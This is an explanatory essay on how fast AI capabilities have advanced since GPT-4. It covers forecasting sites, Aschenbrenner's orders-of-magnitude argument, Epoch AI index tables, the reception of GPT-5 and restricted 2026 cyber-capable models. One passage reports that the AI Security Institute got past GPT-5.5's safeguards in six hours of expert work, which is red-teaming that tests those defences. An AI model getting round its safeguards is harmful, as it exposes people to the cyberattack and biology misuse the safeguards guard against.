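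The forecasting website Metaculus updates its median forecasts continuously, so readers can see when opinion changed. Its question on "weakly general AI" is about when one system will be able to pass a demanding Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the SAT mathematics section and play an old video game. In the first half of 2022, while Google and DeepMind were publishing PaLM and other new systems, the median fell from roughly the early 2040s to around 2030. By the spring of 2023 it had fallen by only a few more years. On the stricter question about a fully general system, which also requires physical skills, the median fell from about 2040 in November 2022 to the early 2030s by the following summer.

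People who followed the research had thus done much of their adjusting before ChatGPT, as had those who revised their benchmark forecasts after Minerva. However, the forecasters are volunteers, and many more joined as AI became popular, so the medians can fall because of the newcomers as well as because existing forecasters changed their minds. The criteria for the weaker question also include some of the things GPT-4 was good at, such as the SAT.

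### Would smaller steps have drawn the same response?

Nobody can test whether the public and policymakers would have reacted the same way in 2023 if OpenAI and its competitors had released several models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a few months apart, so any answer is a matter of judgement.

Most of the political response would probably have come anyway. ChatGPT alone was enough to prompt the Italian order, and very likely the Senate hearing too, since much of the hearing concerned false information, jobs and the memory of social media. ChatGPT was built on a model that was already many months old, which suggests that a small technical step can set off a large public reaction. Smaller releases would also have given journalists and politicians more occasions to write and speak about AI.

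If three or four models had come out over a year, each a little better than the last, the pause letter would probably have been weaker or come later. The letter depended on a model that had just done startlingly well on respected tests and whose name could mark the limit. With smaller steps, no single release would have been the obvious place to stop. The American commitments and the EU threshold would also have lacked a convenient marker, though officials could have picked another model or a round number.

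Hinton was alarmed by a Google model that the public could not use, while developers who had worked with successive versions of GPT-3.5 since March 2022 raised no comparable alarm. With a more gradual series of releases, more people might have got used to each model before the next one arrived, as those developers had. Concern would probably have reached a similar level by the end of 2023, but it would have grown more evenly, with less support for stopping at any particular point.

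## How later model generations compare with the GPT-4 step

Forecasters often ask when the next gain as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 will come. On Epoch's index, models have improved by that much once or twice a year since late 2024. Few people noticed, because each gain was spread over several releases from competing companies.

### Aschenbrenner's factors of ten

The best-known forecast of this kind came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that we should expect another gain as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027. That gain spans two numbered generations, so it is much larger than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school pupil, though he called the analogy "highly imperfect".

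Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude, or "OOMs", which are factors of ten. A hundredfold increase is two OOMs. Since these are logarithms, he can add gains that multiply each other:

growth in effective compute (OOMs) = log₁₀(growth in training compute) + log₁₀(growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result. A method that needs a tenth of the compute adds one order of magnitude (OOM).

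| Source of the gain | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| "Unhobbling" | not counted in OOMs | not counted in OOMs |

"Unhobbling" is his word for removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Examples are RLHF, chain-of-thought prompting and access to tools. He expected such changes to turn chatbots into agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves.

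He put the total growth in effective compute at about 100,000-fold, or five OOMs. His two trends, each half an OOM a year, add up to only four OOMs in four years. Over the 4.8 years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027, they give about 63,000-fold growth, so his total requires slightly faster growth than the trends.

GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.5, or 0.9 OOMs more, and better methods developed in the five to eight months between their training runs would add 0.2 or 0.3 OOMs. At the same pace of one OOM a year, a gain of that size should come every 13 to 15 months.

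### Objections to the method

Aschenbrenner himself raised one objection, the "data wall". Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a copy of much of the internet, holds about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Training on the same text again helps at first, but he cites research where the benefit nearly vanished after 16 repetitions. Without new methods, he wrote, progress would plateau however much companies spent. He expected companies to find such methods, partly because people inside the laboratories were optimistic, but the laboratories were not publishing the research outsiders would need to judge whether that optimism was justified.

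The evidence for algorithmic efficiency is also indirect. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at launch as GPT-3 had, so Aschenbrenner guessed that better methods supplied about half of the growth in effective compute between the two models. But prices also depend on chips, profit margins and competition.

Aschenbrenner's baseline includes a gain that nobody could repeat. Training compute grew about 75-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, in only 15 months, because OpenAI went from a small experiment to using a whole data centre. He acknowledged that this was unusual. After GPT-3, each large increase required a company to build a new cluster.

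The weakest part of the forecast is the conversion from compute to ability. Scaling laws relate compute to loss, but no formula relates five orders of magnitude of compute to the difference between a school pupil and an AI researcher. "Unhobbling" makes this worse because much of the forecast depends on it, yet it isn't counted in that total.

Even so, the forecast has done well on the one measure that covers the whole period. METR's time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, or about 7.3 doublings in four years. GPT-5 added another 4.6 doublings, 63 per cent of that gain in 60 per cent of the time. In May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least 270 times GPT-4's horizon on the same tasks and a larger increase than the whole gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4. However, METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.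 Most of the tasks involve software, so the result does not show that a model can do an AI researcher's whole job.

Aschenbrenner also made a shorter forecast on the first anniversary of GPT-4's release, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on Willison's blog. Aschenbrenner said the previous year would prove to be "the slowest 12 months of AI progress for quite some time to come". By Epoch's figures, the best score rose by 0.3 points in that year and by about 16 in each of the next two.

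### GPT-4.5 and the limits of more pre-training

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, is the closest thing to a test of what more pre-training alone could do. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) called it the company's largest model but "not a frontier model". It scored lower than o1, a reasoning model released ten weeks earlier, on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities. Most reviewers considered GPT-4.5 a modest improvement.

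The extra pre-training clearly gave GPT-4.5 much more factual knowledge. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, GPT-4o answered 28 per cent correctly, o1 55 per cent and GPT-4.5 78 per cent. But GPT-4.5 solved only 2 per cent of professional-level hacking challenges, even with 12 attempts at each. METR tested an earlier checkpoint and estimated its time horizon at about 30 minutes. That is five to six times GPT-4's on METR's 2025 tasks, compared with a ninefold gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

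On Epoch AI's September 2026 table, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, 11.4 points above GPT-4. That gain is larger than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was 7.2 points in an earlier edition. GPT-4.5 looked modest because o1 had already scored 142.7, and because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which like GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, was less than two points behind it.

A higher model number also no longer reliably means more training compute. Epoch has estimated that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which was released just over five months earlier.

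### The disappointment over GPT-5

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. Altman had raised expectations by saying that the model scared him. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* (2025) reports that *New Scientist* took the model's "modest gains" as a sign of slowing progress, and that the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. OpenAI worsened the reaction by withdrawing its older models without warning and leaving users unsure which model was answering them.

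*New Scientist* argued that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Asked for examples, its reporter named MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86, so no later model could gain more than 14 points. This lack of room for a large gain near the maximum score is called saturation. On HumanEval, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67 per cent and GPT-5 solved 93.4 per cent. GPT-5's gain was smaller in points, but it cut the failure rate fivefold, from 33 to 6.6 per cent, while GPT-4 had cut it threefold, from 100 to 33 per cent.

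The gain was clear on harder tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of software repair tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8 per cent and GPT-5 solved 65 per cent.

Epoch AI compared the two generation steps using different benchmarks for each period. It chose widely cited tests that the older model had struggled with, and found dramatic gains in both periods. This selection makes a large gain likely, because people tend to cite the tests on which new models are improving. Epoch also measured gains in percentage points, although going from 90 to 95 per cent may be harder than going from 50 to 55. For three tests it had no results for the original GPT-4 and used results from later versions, so the gain to GPT-5 was probably larger than its figures show. Epoch described the exercise as difficult and subjective.

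The time horizon has no maximum score, so Epoch used it as well. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The second increase was smaller but took less time, 877 days compared with 1,020, so the horizon doubled slightly faster, about every 189 days instead of every 197.

METR's later figures make GPT-5 the larger step. On METR's 2026 tasks, GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's is 214, a factor of 61, while the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shrinks to 23-fold. METR has since corrected an error that inflated recent values by up to a fifth, but even the full correction would leave a factor of about 49. The earlier factors, 36 for GPT-4 and 25 for GPT-5, were therefore not enough to show that GPT-5 was the smaller step.

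Obsolete makes a better case that something had changed since GPT-4. GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, and its successors' ability to do so opened up many new uses at once. A later model may improve just as much by METR's measure without opening up as many new uses. Obsolete also cites a METR experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed they were working faster.

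The disappointment with GPT-5 affected politics. Two days after its release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4, but its reception weakened the case for regulation, which GPT-4's reception had strengthened.

### A large gain in small steps

Models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had already closed most of the gap between the two. Nine of them set a new record in Epoch AI's September 2026 table. An earlier edition of the table had eleven.

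| Record holder | Release | Index | Gain over the last record | Days since the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | 38 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
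| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |

GPT-5 scored 23.8 points more than GPT-4, which is 3.3 times the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It scored more than 20 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but only 2.5 above o3-pro, which was then two months old. Users who had kept up with every release therefore saw a much smaller improvement than those who had used nothing newer than that GPT-4o.

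The gains most like GPT-4's came from o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which together raised the record by 12.7 points in the six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By AI Impacts' formula, o1 was 1.1 years ahead of the earlier trend of eight points a year, or 1.6 years ahead of the six points a year that Epoch finds for non-reasoning models. GPT-4 was at most 0.6 years ahead on the same index. On this evidence, reasoning models broke from the trend more than GPT-4 did, but by far less than AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

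The step to reasoning models caused much less public excitement than the step to GPT-4. The largest gains were in programming, mathematics and science, where most users could not judge them, and OpenAI did not give the models a new GPT number. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to its second generation of reasoning models, announced in December 2024, and that the name would have seemed better deserved.

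The Decoder describes the jumps since GPT-4 as faster but smaller. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it had little competition and a much better model in reserve. Companies now release models almost as soon as they have trained them, and people compare each one with the best rival from the past few weeks. Obsolete therefore calls a second "GPT-4 moment" unlikely, unless a company automates its own research. Such a company would have good reason to keep its advance secret.

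### The models of 2026

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. It fitted a straight line to the models that set records up to June 2026, so later models can be compared with that trend.

| Model | Release | Index | Trend on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1.6 |
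| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 163.1 | −2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 | 1.7 |

Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra after it had fitted the trend line. The 90 per cent range for a new record on the day of Astra's release was 162.0 to 170.8, so Astra's score of 167 is consistent with the trend. Astra scored about 4.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5 after 86 days, which puts it roughly a month ahead of the trend. Even a month may be an overestimate, because the table has no score for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released shortly before Astra.

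OpenAI's announcement of Astra quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, which tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, calling the model a "meaningful step change". OpenAI's own results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, are less dramatic. Astra scored 72.6 per cent, compared with 65.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it took about 40 minutes per task where Sol took 75.

The testing company Artificial Analysis at first found no overall gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. On launch day, Willison (2026) reported that Astra had scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later, after the company had moved to a new version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra six points above GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Fable 5.1, at about 40 per cent of Fable's cost. The gain over GPT-5.6 Sol appeared because the new version used a different set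 of tests.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is harder to place because Epoch's table leaves it out. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a score of 159.2 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Epoch's trend stood at about 160 that month, but the two figures are hard to compare because Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and few results link its scale to the public one.

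The claims of a break concerned cybersecurity. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* called Mythos "a step-change in how AI could be used to target critical systems". There is some evidence of a real effect. Epoch AI reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of the increase may come from other models or from people searching harder.

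OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 nearly as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

The releases of November 2026 continued the pattern of small steps. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also stresses efficiency.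 A capability index would miss much of that improvement because it doesn't count the cost of an answer.

In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but worse than before in many practical respects, and he kept mostly using Claude Opus 5.5.

### Restricted releases

In 2026 the laboratories' best models were again ahead of those most people could use. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, while partners in a programme called Project Glasswing used it to find and repair security flaws. Unlike in 2022, outsiders knew about this gap. OpenAI published no results for GPT-4 until the day of its release, but Anthropic described what Mythos could do while still withholding it, so governments and competitors could respond to the model without having access to it.

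By November, companies were withholding particular abilities more than whole models. TecAdmin describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a similar restriction on GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing. General benchmarks of the public versions may therefore reflect companies' best internal models well in mathematics or writing but poorly in cybersecurity.

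The separation depends on safeguards that may fail. The AI Security Institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version.

Withholding Mythos Preview did not produce another public jump as large as GPT-4's. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, beat the record on Epoch's index by only 0.8 points, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro by then. In 2022 no rival had a model that could raise the public record before GPT-4 came out. Withholding a model can still lead to a large public jump, but only if competitors are far enough behind.

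### When the GPT-4 step is a useful yardstick

The unit works best for adding up progress over a year or more on one scale.

| Generation step | Years between releases | Gain on Epoch's index | Gain in GPT-4 steps | Gain over the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 2.4 | 23.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 1.1 | 17 | 2.4 | 4.5 |

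A forecaster who uses the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as a unit has to say which GPT-3.5 it starts from. The 7.2-point gain starts from the March 2022 model. In the September 2026 table, which omits models from before 2023, GPT-4 is 13.2 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At 14 points a year, the next gain of the same size takes about six months by the first figure and 11 months by the second.

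The GPT-4 step is a poor guide to how people will react to a new model. The public responds to the gain over the last model it knew, so GPT-5 could be worth more than three GPT-4 steps and still disappoint. The unit is also a poor measure of training compute, since GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. It does not show what a model will newly be able to do, either. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, a result nobody could have predicted from index points.

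The same newsletter reports that OpenAI has proposed another measure for pacing AI development, the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.20 corresponds to a perplexity of about 3.3. It doesn't depend on exam questions, version numbers or rivals' release dates. But it reflects only pre-training, so it would probably show GPT-4.5 as a large advance and could miss most of what made o1 better than GPT-4o.
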